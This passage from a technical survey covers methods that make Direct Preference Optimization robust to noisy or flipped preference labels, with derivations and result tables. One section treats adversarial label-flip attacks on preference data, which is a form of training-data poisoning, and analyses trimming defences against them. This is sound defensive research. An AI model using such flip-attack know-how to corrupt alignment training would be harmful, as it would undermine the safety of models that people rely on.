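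The second half of the theory concerns what a policy needs to get right. Nishimori and colleagues show that ranking is enough. If the policy's gains over the reference model put responses in the same order as their true rewards, the change in expected reward is

E_π[r] − E_ref[r] = Cov_ref(r, π/π_ref)

The covariance is positive whenever the probabilities of better responses have been multiplied by a larger factor. The common symmetric losses preserve the ranking at their minimum if the data is unlimited and covers every possible comparison, and if the noise rate is the same for all pairs.

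Symmetric losses do not preserve the size of a preference. For any response that wins more than half of its recorded labels, the average loss keeps falling as the margin grows, though for some of these losses it stops falling once the margin reaches a fixed cap. A 60% preference and a 99% preference therefore have the same target, whereas DPO would still keep their targets well apart with 20% of labels flipped. This matters most for ambiguous pairs, where a modest margin is correct.

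### A fixed loss that already weights pairs

The sigmoid loss, ℓ(m) = σ(−m), is one of the two that Nishimori and colleagues tried on language models. Its coefficient is

σ(m) σ(−m)

which is DPO's coefficient multiplied by the probability that the policy assigns to the label. The table compares it with the others at ε = 0.2.

| Margin m | DPO | cDPO | rDPO | UDPO | Sigmoid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
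| 3 | 0.05 | −0.15 | 0.38 | 0.04 | 0.05 |
| 1.39 | 0.20 | 0 | 0.53 | 0.14 | 0.16 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.83 | 0.30 | 0.25 |
| −2 | 0.88 | 0.68 | 1.21 | 0.23 | 0.10 |
| −4 | 0.98 | 0.78 | 1.32 | 0.05 | 0.02 |

The coefficient falls at negative margins because of the symmetry condition. Differentiating that condition gives the same coefficient at m and −m, so a loss that reduces the weight on pairs the policy has already learned must reduce it equally on pairs the policy contradicts by the same margin. The ramp loss, the other loss tested on language models, has a constant coefficient between −1 and 1 that drops to zero outside that range. The "unhinged" loss, 1 − m, also meets the condition, but its coefficient is constant everywhere, so it weights all pairs equally. *ROPO* (2024) had earlier mixed the sigmoid loss with the DPO loss.

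Nishimori and colleagues compared these losses on a toy task, training a small reward model on 10,000 pairs of handwritten digits in which the larger digit has the higher reward. With 20% of labels flipped, accuracy was 73.9% with the logistic loss that DPO uses, 74.0% with the unhinged loss, 85.6% with the sigmoid loss and 86.8% with the ramp loss. The unhinged loss has the same theoretical guarantee as the sigmoid and ramp losses, so the guarantee alone cannot explain why those two did better. The reason is probably how they weight pairs, since the model made a hundred passes over the data, enough to memorise flipped labels. The sigmoid loss also did better than DPO in language model experiments with injected label flips.

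The drawback is that the sigmoid loss also downweights hard pairs with correct labels. At a margin of −2 it gives a pair about an eighth of DPO's coefficient, and at −4 less than a fiftieth. The more strongly the policy favours an answer saying that winter is cold because the Earth is further from the Sun, the less a correct label does to change that. Wu and colleagues consider confident errors with verified labels the most useful mathematical pairs, but this loss gives them almost no weight. The method also depends on the policy being right early on. Every margin starts at zero, where all pairs have a coefficient of 0.25, so the first few hundred updates weight flipped and correct labels alike and determine which of them the loss later discounts.

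## Why weights should differ between pairs, and how they can be learned

The corrections in the previous section apply one formula to every pair. The weights that would restore the clean target margin can be calculated, and they differ between pairs even when every pair has the same noise rate.

### The weights that would undo the noise

Take two responses to one prompt, A and B, and suppose that a share q of the recorded labels favours A. Give each label for A the weight g⁺ and each label for B the weight g⁻. If m is the margin in favour of A, the average weighted loss is

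−q g⁺ log σ(m) − (1 − q) g⁻ log σ(−m)

Its derivative is −q g⁺ σ(−m) + (1 − q) g⁻ σ(m). Setting this to zero gives

σ(m) / σ(−m) = q g⁺ / ((1 − q) g⁻)

The left-hand side equals e^m, so the target margin is

m* = logit(q) + log(g⁺/g⁻)

Qu, Li and Yuan (2026), in *Metadata-Free Meta-Reweighted Direct Preference Optimization under Noisy Preference Labels*, use this result as the basis for learning weights. The clean target is logit(η), where η is the true preference for A, so the weights restore it when

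log(g⁺/g⁻) = logit(η) − logit(q)

In the running example, the true preference is 90% and a fifth of labels are flipped, so q is 74%. The difference in log-odds is 2.20 − 1.05 = 1.15, so a label for A must get e^1.15 = 3.16 times the weight of a label for B. Counting labels gives the same answer. Of 100 labels, 74 favour A and 26 favour B. If each of the 26 counts as 0.316 of a label, they add up to 8.2, and A's share rises to 74 out of 82.2, or 90%.

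The ratio depends heavily on how clear the true preference is, even with the same 20% of flips everywhere:

| True preference, η | Recorded preference, q | Ratio g⁺/g⁻ needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| 0.60 | 0.56 | 1.18 |
| 0.90 | 0.74 | 3.16 |
| 0.99 | 0.79 | 25.7 |

The ratios vary even more widely when flip rates differ between pairs. If labellers are wrong 90% of the time on one kind of pair, a true preference of 90% appears in the labels as q = 18%, and the ratio has to be 41.

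Only the ratio matters for the target, so many choices of weight would do. A natural one is the probability that the label is right. In the running example, a label for A is right 97% of the time (0.72 out of 0.74) and a label for B 31% of the time (0.08 out of 0.26), and 0.97/0.31 is again 3.16. This choice works whenever flips are equally likely in both directions. If the policy's margin m for the recorded label is already correct, the probability is

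σ(m + log((1 − ε)/ε))

which is the same w that appears in the UDPO coefficient. The added term is 1.39 at 20% flips and zero at 50%.

### Weights that ignore which response was chosen

If a pair gets the same weight whichever way its label points, g⁺ equals g⁻, the extra term is zero and the target stays at logit(q). Any weight based only on the prompt, the size of the quality gap or the amount of disagreement between annotators has this property. It cannot correct what a pair teaches. It can only decide which pairs get the model's limited capacity and training steps. (The analysis by Zhu, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *PORT*, also assumes weights that don't change when the responses are swapped, and it shows that they lower an upper bound on the bias in the gradient, not that they restore the target.)

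Giving unreliable pairs less weight is often enough. When every pair's flip rate is below one half, every target already has the right sign. Using fewer training steps on unreliable pairs then leaves more steps for the others and gives the policy less chance to memorise errors.

Such a weight can also help when the policy does not distinguish reliable pairs from unreliable ones. Suppose two kinds of pair are equally common and the policy has a single margin for both. The recorded labels favour the better response 90% of the time for one kind and 18% for the other. With equal weights, the target for that margin is 0.16. Cutting the weight of the unreliable pairs to a tenth raises the target to 1.62, because the reliable pairs then have most of the total weight.

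But if the policy does distinguish the two kinds, the margin on the unreliable kind still moves towards −1.52, only more slowly. A weight of zero stops that movement, but the policy then learns nothing from those pairs. If most annotators share the misconception about winter, dropping their labels leaves the policy's answers about winter as they were, except for what it learns from other pairs.

### Estimating a flip rate for each pair

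Xu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *When Human Preferences Flip*, estimate each pair's flip rate instead of choosing a weight. They argue that annotators' errors depend on the content, for example because long or convoluted responses are tiring to compare. Their method, FA-DPO, uses the same loss as UDPO but gives each pair its own ε, which a logistic regression predicts from six features. These are the average and absolute difference of the two responses' lengths, log-likelihoods and implicit rewards (β times the gain).

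None of the six features changes when the responses are swapped. The coefficient does change, because it also contains the margin:

σ(−m) × (1 − 2ε) σ(m) / [(1 − 2ε) σ(m) + ε]

A flip rate can therefore be estimated without using the label, but the resulting correction still depends on the label. At ε = 0.5 the coefficient is zero and the pair has no effect on training. Above 0.5 it is negative, so training favours the response labelled as rejected. With ε = 0.9 and a margin of zero, the coefficient is −0.40.

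It is difficult to learn that ε is 0.9. A recorded preference of 18% fits a true preference of 90% with a 90% flip rate just as well as a true preference of 10% with a 10% flip rate. More noisy labels can't distinguish these two cases, so the method needs another source of information. Xu and colleagues rely on the tendency of neural networks to learn general patterns before they memorise exceptions. They warm up the flip model using what the policy has learned early in training, then update the two in turn. If the policy has already learned the annotators' misconception by then, the flip model will learn it too.

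### A second optimisation that sets the weights

Another approach is to learn the weights from how well the trained policy performs. An inner optimisation trains the policy on the weighted noisy pairs, and an outer one adjusts the weights so that the trained policy does better on a separate signal, usually a small set of pairs with trusted labels. This nested setup is called bilevel optimisation, and using it to learn the weights is a form of meta-learning.

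Qu and colleagues prove that the arrangement can recover the clean target for every pair. The outer loss, measured on clean labels, is lowest at logit(η), while the inner training settles at logit(q) + log(g⁺/g⁻). Because the ratio g⁺/g⁻ can take any positive value, the best weights make these two values equal.

The assumptions are strong:

- The outer labels follow the true preferences.
- Whether a pair enters the training set or the outer set does not depend on its true label, and every pair has some chance of entering either.
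- Data is unlimited.
- The policy and the weighting function are flexible enough to set each pair's margin and weights independently of all the others.

Running DPO on clean labels for every kind of pair would reach the same target, so the theorem does not show that weighting is better than using clean data directly. Qu and colleagues present it as a result about what can be recovered in the ideal case. It is useful in practice because it shows that the weight must depend on the label and on the strength of the true preference.

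### How PACMR-DPO learns its weights

Their practical method, PACMR-DPO, replaces the free weights with a small neural network that has two hidden layers of 64 and 16 units. The network takes two inputs for each pair: the margin m and the sum of the two responses' implicit rewards. Its outputs are two numbers, a and b, and the pair's weight is

g = σ(a m + b)

Swapping the two responses reverses the sign of m but leaves the sum unchanged, so only m reflects which response the label favors, while the sum adjusts the slope and threshold. Training starts from a = 1 and b = 0. The probability that a label is right follows the same formula with a = 1 and b = log((1 − ε)/ε), so the starting weight is correct when half the labels are flipped. At lower noise rates, it gives contradicted labels too little weight. For example, a label that agrees with a 90% preference starts with 9 times the weight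 of one that contradicts it, but if 20% of labels are flipped, the ratio should be 3.16.

PACMR-DPO also does without trusted labels. In their place it uses the idea that rewording a prompt should not change which response is better. Every ten training steps, the method updates the weighting network as follows:

1. It weights a batch of training pairs and takes a trial step with the policy.
2. It draws 64 other pairs from the same noisy dataset and ignores their labels. For each one it also has a version of the prompt translated from English to Chinese and back. The responses stay as they were, since rewriting them might change which is better.
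3. If the policy after the trial step is at least 60% sure which response is better under the original prompt, that verdict becomes a pseudo-label. Less certain pairs are left out.
4. The outer loss is the DPO loss on the pseudo-label under the translated prompt.
5. The network changes its weights in the direction that would have lowered the outer loss. The method then discards the trial step and updates the policy with the new weights.

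The fifth step requires the inner product of each training pair's loss gradient with d, the outer loss gradient. If the product is positive, training on the pair also lowers the outer loss, so the pair's weight should rise, and if it is negative, the weight should fall. Song and colleagues used a similar comparison to show that faulty pairs tend to conflict with the rest of the data.

The exact calculation keeps a record of the whole trial step in memory, which is expensive for a language model. PACMR-DPO instead shifts the policy's parameters θ a small distance h along d, measures each pair's loss, and then does the same in the opposite direction:

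inner product ≈ [L(θ + h d) − L(θ − h d)] / 2h

The method needs only two passes through the model for the whole batch, with no further gradients. It also trains only LoRA adapters, which are small matrices added to a frozen model. As a result, Qu and colleagues could train a 7-billion-parameter model on four graphics cards with 24 GB of memory each.

### Results with random flips

The experiments used Llama-2-7B, trained for one pass over TL;DR or HH-RLHF with the responses swapped in a random 20%, 30% or 40% of pairs. GPT-5.1 compared each method's answers to 800 test prompts with those of standard DPO trained on the same flipped data. It judged each pair of answers in both orders, and inconsistent verdicts counted as ties. The table gives each method's wins minus losses against standard DPO, in percentage points.

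| Method | TL;DR, 20% | TL;DR, 30% | TL;DR, 40% | HH, 20% | HH, 30% | HH, 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| cDPO | −22 | −24 | −15 | −21 | −21 | −9 |
| rDPO | 33 | 41 | 41 | 25 | 33 | 22 |
| Dr.DPO | 44 | 52 | 37 | 40 | 44 | 24 |
| Fixed weight σ(m) | 44 | 53 | 37 | 45 | 49 | 20 |
| Learned weights, trusted labels | 41 | 52 | 53 | 41 | 59 | 23 |
| PACMR-DPO | 48 | 53 | 50 | 45 | 61 | 24 |

Figures in different columns cannot be compared, because standard DPO itself gets worse as the noise rises. Within a column, each figure has a sampling error of about 2.5 points, based on 800 prompts, and the experiment used only one random seed.

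PACMR-DPO beats standard DPO everywhere, but so do most of the simpler methods. cDPO and rDPO used the true rate of injected flips, which no one would know in practice. Even so, cDPO did worse than standard DPO throughout. This result fits cDPO's tendency to shrink margins that noise has already shrunk.

The most informative comparison is with the fixed weight σ(m), the rule from which PACMR-DPO's network starts. This weight turns DPO's coefficient into that of the sigmoid loss. Dr.DPO, which uses a formula to reduce the weight of high-loss pairs, also weights pairs in proportion to σ(m) at the setting used here, which would explain why the two rules score almost the same on TL;DR. Compared with the fixed weight, learning the weights added 13 points on TL;DR at 40% flips, 11 on HH at 30%, and at most 4 in the other four settings. Much of the benefit therefore comes from the shape of the starting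 rule, which needs no outer objective.

The results may slightly overstate the method's advantage because they use a 60% confidence threshold, which gave the best result of three thresholds in five of the six settings. With 20% flips on TL;DR, PACMR-DPO leads standard DPO by 48 points at the 60% threshold, 45 at 55%, and 34 at 70%. The two large gains over Dr.DPO, which occur in the settings where learning helped most, are smaller at 70% but do not disappear.

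The average weights show how well the network separated flipped pairs from the rest. The last column is the flipped pairs' share of the total weight before DPO's own coefficient is applied.

| Dataset | Pairs flipped | Mean weight, unflipped | Mean weight, flipped | Flipped pairs' share of weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TL;DR | 20% | 0.72 | 0.33 | 10% |
| TL;DR | 30% | 0.69 | 0.39 | 20% |
| TL;DR | 40% | 0.56 | 0.41 | 33% |
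| HH | 20% | 0.54 | 0.39 | 15% |
| HH | 30% | 0.54 | 0.40 | 24% |
| HH | 40% | 0.52 | 0.50 | 39% |

With 20% of labels flipped on TL;DR, the weights roughly halved the influence of the flipped labels. With 40% flipped on HH, the weights barely changed that influence, yet PACMR-DPO led standard DPO by 24 points, so most of that lead probably comes from something other than the weights. The weights may separate correct from incorrect labels on HH better than this result suggests, because many of the original labels were wrong and flipping those made them correct.

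### Learning weights from trusted labels

To test the consistency objective, Qu and colleagues trained the same weighting network with trusted labels as the outer signal. They took 256 pairs from TL;DR and 512 from HH, had three language models check the labels, and flipped a label when all three marked it as wrong. The table of wins and losses shows that this version did about as well as PACMR-DPO. Qu and colleagues suggest that a few hundred pairs may represent the full range of preferences poorly. It is also possible that the outer signal matters less than the starting rule in both versions.

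Two other methods give the weighting network more information about each pair. *Aligner, Diagnose Thyself* (Li, Zhao and Zhang, 2026) combines three signals: the difference in perplexity between the two responses (perplexity is higher when the policy assigns lower probability to a text's tokens), the pair's DPO loss, and the policy's uncertainty about the next token. The outer objective is the loss on a small, clean set of pairs.

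*Aligner, Diagnose Thyself* describes combining the three signals as essential for covering the blind spots of any single one, but the published ablation supports a weaker claim. With 30% of labels flipped, Llama-2-7B ranked 97.1% of test pairs correctly with all three signals, 95.8% with perplexity difference alone, 88.4% with the loss alone and 84.7% with uncertainty alone. Adding the other two signals to perplexity difference therefore removed almost a third of the remaining errors, but perplexity difference alone was already much more accurate than either of the others. The test used Golden HH, a version of HH-RLHF in which GPT-4 rewrote the chosen responses. A consistent difference in style between chosen and rejected responses should make flipped pairs unusually easy to spot. Li and colleagues also report improvements on WebGPT and Chatbot Arena, where the noise comes from real human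 disagreement.

In their analysis, a high loss sharply reduces a pair's weight, which would also suppress hard but correct pairs.

MetaPO, another 2026 method, addresses this problem by tracking each pair over time. According to Qu and colleagues, its inputs are how the pair's margin has changed, how much its learning fluctuates, and how far the policy has moved from the reference model. This history could help distinguish pairs that have the same margin at a given moment. For example, if two pairs are both at −2, the margin of a hard but correct pair may be rising steadily as the policy learns, while that of a flipped pair may be falling as the policy learns from similar pairs. Qu and colleagues note that methods of this type usually still need a validation set with fairly reliable labels.

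A third kind of outer signal is new text from the policy. In *Alignment through Meta-Weighted Online Sampling* (2025), a similar network gives low weights to existing pairs that fit the current policy poorly, which makes their prompts more likely to be chosen for generating new responses. This reduces dependence on the old pairs, but the new responses also need labels.

### Errors that survive a rewording

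A consistency objective rewards stable judgements, even when they are wrong. Suppose the policy prefers the answer that winter happens because the Earth is farther from the Sun. It will probably still prefer that answer when the question is reworded. The pseudo-label is then wrong, the outer loss is low, and the network learns to raise the weight of pairs that strengthen the misconception and lower the weight of pairs that would correct it.

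Qu and colleagues measured how often this could happen, using a policy trained on the original labels. On HH, among pairs above the 60% threshold, the verdict stayed the same after back-translation for 97.2% but matched the original label for only 75.6%. Even if every changed verdict had contradicted the label, at least 21.6% of these pairs had a stable verdict that contradicted it. For TL;DR, the figure is 11.4%. Some of those labels are wrong, so the policy will sometimes have been right, but consistency doesn't show when. A policy trained on flipped labels would probably do worse.

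Back-translation is also a mild test. It moved the predicted preference by an average of 4.5 percentage points on HH and 7.6 on TL;DR. It leaves the responses unchanged, so a bias towards one of their features, such as length or a flattering tone, affects both versions alike.

The recovery theorem also no longer applies when pseudo-labels replace trusted labels. A pseudo-label records only which response the policy ranks higher, so a 65% preference and a 99% preference have the same unlimited target.

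Random flips are the easiest case for this approach. They follow no pattern, so the general pattern in the data remains correct and the policy's stable judgements tend to be right. But the pairs in Olmo's data that rewarded compliance with harmful requests formed a pattern that the policy could learn and apply consistently. The PACMR-DPO experiments did not include errors of that kind.

Trusted labels could reveal such a pattern, but only if the trusted set contains enough examples. A random set of 512 pairs will include about 26 affected pairs if one pair in 20 is affected, but only two or three if one in 200 is. The weighting network's inputs must also distinguish the affected pairs from the others. PACMR-DPO's network receives only the margin and the sum of the implicit rewards, so it has to give a flipped pair and a hard but correct pair the same weight whenever those two numbers match,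 however good the trusted labels are.

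## Down-weighting or relabelling pairs by the model's own margin

PACMR-DPO learns how to turn a pair's margin into a weight. Other methods fix the formula in advance, which adds almost no computation because DPO already computes the margin. The margin reflects what the policy has learned from the rest of the data, so a strongly negative one suggests the label may be wrong. Some formulas reduce such a pair's effect on training, and others reverse it.

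### Dr. DPO and the sigmoid loss

Wu, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Robust Alignment of Language Models*, replace DPO's average loss with

L = −β′ log mean[σ(m)^(1/β′)]

The mean runs over the pairs in a batch, and β′ is a temperature, separate from DPO's own β. (This team did not propose gradient utility, which came from a different Wu and colleagues.) The gradient of this loss, called Dr. DPO, is DPO's gradient with an extra weight on each pair:

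w = σ(m)^(1/β′) / mean[σ(m)^(1/β′)]

At the default β′ = 1, the loss becomes −log mean[σ(m)], and each pair's coefficient is

σ(m) σ(−m) / mean[σ(m)]

The numerator is the coefficient of the sigmoid loss. The denominator is the same for every pair in the batch, so it changes the length of the step but not its direction. At the start, every σ(m) is 0.5 and the step is twice as long as under the sigmoid loss. As the policy comes to agree with more labels, the step shrinks towards the length it would have under the sigmoid loss.

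A lower temperature β′ more heavily discounts labels that disagree with the model's margin m. For a given batch, the coefficient peaks at m = −log β′, which is 0.69 at β′ = 0.5 and −0.69 at β′ = 2. As β′ approaches infinity, the weights become equal and the method reduces to DPO.

Wu and colleagues derive the formula from distributionally robust optimisation, which normally trains a model for the worst case among all datasets close to the real one. That worst case would give flipped labels more weight. Their formula instead uses the best case, the pair weights that minimise the sum of the loss and a penalty for moving far from equal weights.

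The paper's illustration makes the method look more selective than it usually is. It uses one correct pair with a loss of 0.1 and one flipped pair with a loss of 1.0. At β′ = 0.1, their weights are about 2 and 0, so the flipped pair drops out. At the recommended β′ = 1, the weights are 1.42 and 0.58. Each weight also depends on the other pairs in the batch. In a batch of one pair, the weight is always 1, so a training program that computes the loss on one pair at a time and adds up the gradients runs ordinary DPO.

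With a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model on HH-RLHF and the original labels, Dr. DPO ranked 66.2% of test pairs correctly and DPO ranked 63.6%. When 40% of the labels were flipped at random, these figures fell to 58.8% and 55.2%. GPT-4 also compared each model's answers with the chosen responses in the dataset. With the flips, DPO's win rate fell from 54.4% to 49.0%, but Dr. DPO's rose from 56.7% to 61.7%. Random flips should not make a model better, so this win rate must depend on something besides how well the model learned the preferences.

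### ROPO's loss and filter

The sigmoid loss almost ignores a pair that the policy strongly contradicts. *ROPO* keeps some of DPO's push on such pairs by adding the two losses together:

L = 4α/(1 + α)² × [−log σ(m) + α σ(−m)]

The factor in front only scales the largest coefficient to 1. The coefficient is

4α/(1 + α)² × σ(−m) × [1 + α σ(m)]

With the default α of 14, it peaks near a margin of zero, then falls towards a minimum of about a quarter of the peak. The table gives each method's coefficient relative to its own value at a margin of zero.

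| Margin m | DPO | ROPO, α = 14 | Dr. DPO, β′ = 1 | Dr. DPO, β′ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.09 | 0.17 | 0.18 | 0.34 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| −2 | 1.76 | 0.59 | 0.42 | 0.10 |
| −4 | 1.96 | 0.31 | 0.07 | 0.003 |

ROPO also removes pairs. It assigns every pair a weight between 0 and 1, and the weights must add up to a fixed share of the number of pairs. For a given policy, the best weights are 1 for the pairs with the lowest losses and 0 for the rest. Training therefore alternates between updating the policy and discarding, by default, the 20% of pairs with the highest losses.

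A discarded pair may have had a useful prompt. For each discarded pair, the policy writes several new responses to the prompt, and ROPO pairs each new response with each of the two original ones, always marking the original as chosen. It then adds the candidate pair with the lowest loss to the dataset. ROPO therefore doesn't have to decide which original response was better. But the policy already fits the lowest-loss candidate best, so training on it may change the policy little. Always marking the original as chosen also produces wrong labels once the policy writes better responses than the dataset contains.

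When Llama-2-7B was trained on TL;DR with some labels deliberately flipped, flipped pairs made up 60% of the highest-loss fifth of pairs under ROPO's loss and about 34% under DPO's. The paper attributes the difference to the ROPO loss being better at distinguishing flipped pairs from the rest. But for a fixed policy, both losses fall as the margin rises, so they rank the pairs in the same order. The difference must therefore come from training, because a policy trained with ROPO fits fewer of the flipped labels and the losses on those pairs stay high.

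With 20% of the preference labels flipped on TL;DR, ROPO's advantage over DPO grew with longer training. Between one epoch and three, Mistral-7B's win rate against the reference summaries fell from 56.8% to 48.6% with DPO and rose from 68.8% to 77.8% with ROPO.

An ablation with Mistral-7B on UltraFeedback separates the effects of the method's parts. The scores are win rates against text-davinci-003, an old and fairly weak model.

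| Method | No added flips | 20% flips | 40% flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 90.6% | 86.2% | 82.7% |
| ROPO loss only | 89.2% | 87.6% | 86.3% |
| ROPO loss and filter | 89.4% | 88.2% | 88.1% |
| Full method | 91.1% | 88.6% | 87.7% |

The paper calls the filter the most effective part, but the loss accounts for about two-thirds of the gain at both flip rates. Without added flips, the loss alone did slightly worse than DPO, although that DPO score came from a separately published model.

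Zhu, Shi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Keep the Best, Forget the Rest* that ambiguous pairs can dominate DPO's gradient when the reference model fits human preferences poorly. Their method, RAPPO, also filters pairs, dropping the hardest ones from the loss. On PKU-SafeRLHF, RAPPO's helpfulness score was 34.8% higher than DPO's and its harmlessness score was 21.0% lower. If higher means safer on that scale, the filter made the model more helpful but less safe. That would be plausible, since pairs that teach a model to refuse may be among the hardest for a reference model that tends to comply.

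### Moving the target margin

Sun, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Preference Optimization via Dynamic Target Margins*, change how large a margin each pair should reach. Their method, γ-PO, subtracts a target γ from the margin before computing the loss:

L = −log σ(m − γ)

The pair coefficient becomes σ(γ − m), so with a higher target γ, the coefficient stays large until the margin m is higher. Some earlier methods use one target for all pairs. γ-PO sets each pair's target by minimising this loss plus a penalty, with strength τ, for unequal targets. Lowering a target always reduces the loss, and the reduction is largest for pairs with low margins, so those pairs end up with below-average targets and high-margin pairs with above-average ones.

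Suppose the common target is 1, and γ-PO raises it to 1.3 for a pair at m = 2 and lowers it to 0.7 for a pair at m = −2. The first pair's coefficient rises from 0.27 to 0.33, while the second's falls only from 0.95 to 0.94. The penalty is defined only for positive targets, and even a target of zero would give the second pair a coefficient of 0.88, the same as in DPO. So when the policy disagrees with a label, γ-PO cannot give the pair less weight than ordinary DPO does. Its main effect is to keep training on pairs that the policy already ranks as labelled.

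Sun and colleagues relate γ-PO to label smoothing by finding the smoothing rate at which the two losses are equal. (They call the smoothed loss rDPO, but the formula is cDPO's.) The gradients can still differ when the losses are equal. On the pair at m = 2, γ-PO makes the gradient larger, whereas smoothing would make it smaller.

The results also suggest that γ-PO is not mainly a correction for noise. Sun and colleagues added it to SimPO, a relative of DPO that has no reference model and averages the log-likelihood over tokens. With Mistral-7B, this raised the average score on two chat benchmarks by 2.1 points with no added label flips, 1.4 points with 10% of labels flipped and 1.6 points with 20%. If γ-PO worked mainly by resisting wrong labels, its gain should grow as more labels are flipped.

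### Trimming pairs that an attacker could exploit

An attacker who chooses which labels to flip may pick pairs whose margins don't reveal the flip. *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (October 2026) therefore ignores the margin and considers how much damage a flip could do to each pair.

The theory covers log-linear policies, in which only the last layer learns. Let v be the difference between the feature vectors of the chosen and rejected responses. The gradient of the loss on a pair is −β σ(−m) v, and after a flip it is β σ(m) v. Since σ(m) and σ(−m) add up to 1, the flip shifts the gradient by exactly βv, whatever the policy has learned. The size of that shift,

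s = β‖v‖

is therefore known before training starts, and it is the same whichever response the label favours.

Trim-K takes an upper limit K on the number of flips and removes the K pairs with the largest s. Soft-Trim-K keeps them, but gives the pair ranked j the weight

a_j = exp(−(K + 1 − j)/τ)

A small τ approaches Trim-K and a large one approaches DPO. In both cases the paper bounds how far the gradient on the attacked data can be from DPO's gradient on clean data. With N pairs in total, s_j for the score at rank j and S for the sum of the K largest scores, the bound for Trim-K is

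(K s_(K+1) + S)/N + K s_(K+1)/(N − K)

The first term covers the bias from throwing pairs away, and the second covers flips hidden among the remaining pairs. For Soft-Trim-K, let W be the sum of all the weights, D the total weight removed and s̄ the average score. The bound is

[D s̄ + Σ(1 − a_j) s_j]/W + [a_K S + K s_(K+1)]/W

where the sum runs over the top K pairs. Dividing either bound by the curvature of the objective limits how far the trained parameters can drift, for any length of training.

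These formulas do not prove that trimming helps. Without any defence, K flips can shift DPO's gradient by at most S/N, and both bounds already include that amount. For example, with 10,000 pairs and a limit of 1,000 flips, if the top 1,000 scores average 1.5 and the next score is 0.8, the Trim-K bound is 0.32, while the flips can shift undefended DPO's gradient by at most 0.15. A tighter version of the Trim-K bound uses the actual bias from trimming, but computing that bias requires the clean labels.

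The evidence for trimming comes from experiments that trained log-linear policies on 160,000 pairs from Stanford Human Preferences, using fixed sentence embeddings. The attacks flipped 30% of the labels. When they targeted the highest-scoring pairs, which are exactly the pairs the defence removes, the trained policy's KL divergence from the clean DPO policy was 0.155 for DPO, 0.064 for Soft-Trim-K and 0.018 for Trim-K. Against an attack aimed at a particular target policy, with a penalty on moving far from the reference model, the divergence fell only from 0.130 for DPO to 0.123 for Soft-Trim-K and 0.118 for Trim-K. At smaller attack budgets, losing clean data can do more harm than the flips.

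The score does not depend on the policy's behaviour, so a mistaken policy cannot distort it. But the score is not evidence that a label is wrong. Filtering by it removes the pairs whose responses differ most, and these are often the most informative.

### Estimating whether each label is right

RE-PO, by Cao, Xu and colleagues (2026), treats the true preference as unknown and estimates it with expectation-maximisation (EM), which alternates between two steps. The first step computes the probability that each label is correct. The second uses those probabilities as weights to update the policy, and also updates an estimate of each annotator's reliability. An earlier version of the paper was titled *Latent Collective Preference Optimization* (2025).

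For the DPO loss, this probability is the w from the UDPO coefficient, with the annotator's own reliability ρ in place of 1 − ε:

w = ρ σ(m) / [ρ σ(m) + (1 − ρ) σ(−m)]

The pair's coefficient is again w − σ(m). If ρ is above one half, w is larger than σ(m), so the pair never pushes the policy against its recorded label.

RE-PO adds information about the annotator. In standard EM, each annotator's new reliability is the average w over that person's labels. For a pair at m = −2, w is 0.72 and the coefficient is 0.60 if the annotator is right 95% of the time, but w is 0.14 and the coefficient is 0.02 if the annotator is right 55% of the time. RE-PO can therefore give two pairs with the same margin different coefficients, unlike a formula based on the margin alone. This advantage disappears when a dataset has only one AI judge, because there is only one reliability to estimate. And if most annotators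 share a misconception that the policy has learned from them, the labels that reflect it raise their estimated reliability.

*RE-PO* lists varying expertise and low-effort feedback among the causes of wrong labels. Per-annotator reliability works well for both, but less well for errors confined to one topic, since the same person may label cooking questions very well and astronomy questions very badly.

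wDPO, from March 2026, combines two responses to noise by correcting some pairs and capping the influence of others. A cap limits the harm from a wrong label without first deciding whether it is wrong, but it also limits what the policy can learn from a hard pair with a correct label.

### PLC-DPO's three states

Cho and colleagues go further and let a pair push the policy against its own label. PLC-DPO splits each pair between three states: clean, flipped and tied. It first standardises the margin using running estimates of the average and standard deviation over recent batches:

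z = (m − average) / standard deviation

Each state has a starting weight p, which the evidence then scales:

- clean: p_clean × e^(z/τ_dir)
- flipped: p_flip × e^(−z/τ_dir)
- tied: p_tie × e^(−|z|/τ_tie)

Dividing these by their sum gives the routing weights, q. The clean state uses the DPO loss L(m), the flipped state uses L(−m), and the tied state uses L(−|m|), which always pushes the margin towards zero. PLC-DPO mixes the result with ordinary DPO:

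(1 − g) L(m) + g [q_clean L(m) + q_flip L(−m) + q_tie L(−|m|)]

The gate g is small when the routing weights are nearly equal and large when one state dominates:

g = γ × [(largest q − 1/3) / (2/3)]^κ

γ is zero during a warm-up period, so the policy trains with plain DPO. Then γ rises to its maximum. The main experiments used τ_dir = 0.55, τ_tie = 1.15, κ = 0.8, a maximum γ of 0.85 and a warm-up lasting 7% of training.

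Suppose the flipped winter pair has a margin of −0.5, and recent margins average 0.1 with a standard deviation of 0.3. Then z is −2. (Cho and colleagues used β = 0.01, which keeps margins small.) The example assumes starting weights of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1, since the published settings omit them.

| State | Starting weight | Evidence | Product | Routing weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0.8 | 0.026 | 0.021 | 0.5% |
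| Flipped | 0.1 | 38.0 | 3.80 | 99.0% |
| Tied | 0.1 | 0.18 | 0.018 | 0.5% |

The gate is 0.85 × 0.988 = 0.84. DPO would train the model towards the distance explanation with a coefficient of 0.62. PLC-DPO gives the pair a coefficient of −0.21, which trains the model towards the tilt explanation that the annotator rejected.

The method is simpler than its three losses suggest. L(−|m|) is just the DPO loss on whichever label the policy disagrees with, so every term is a loss on either the recorded label or the reversed one. If b is the total weight on the reversed label, the coefficient is

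σ(−m) − b

That is cDPO's coefficient with a separate smoothing rate for each pair. Here b is 0.83, so the coefficient is 0.62 − 0.83 = −0.21. With this formula, the most strongly contradicted labels do not get reversed. If the margins were more spread out and a pair at m = −2 had the same z, its coefficient would be 0.88 − 0.83 = 0.05, because the policy would already favour the reversed label by more than the method's target.

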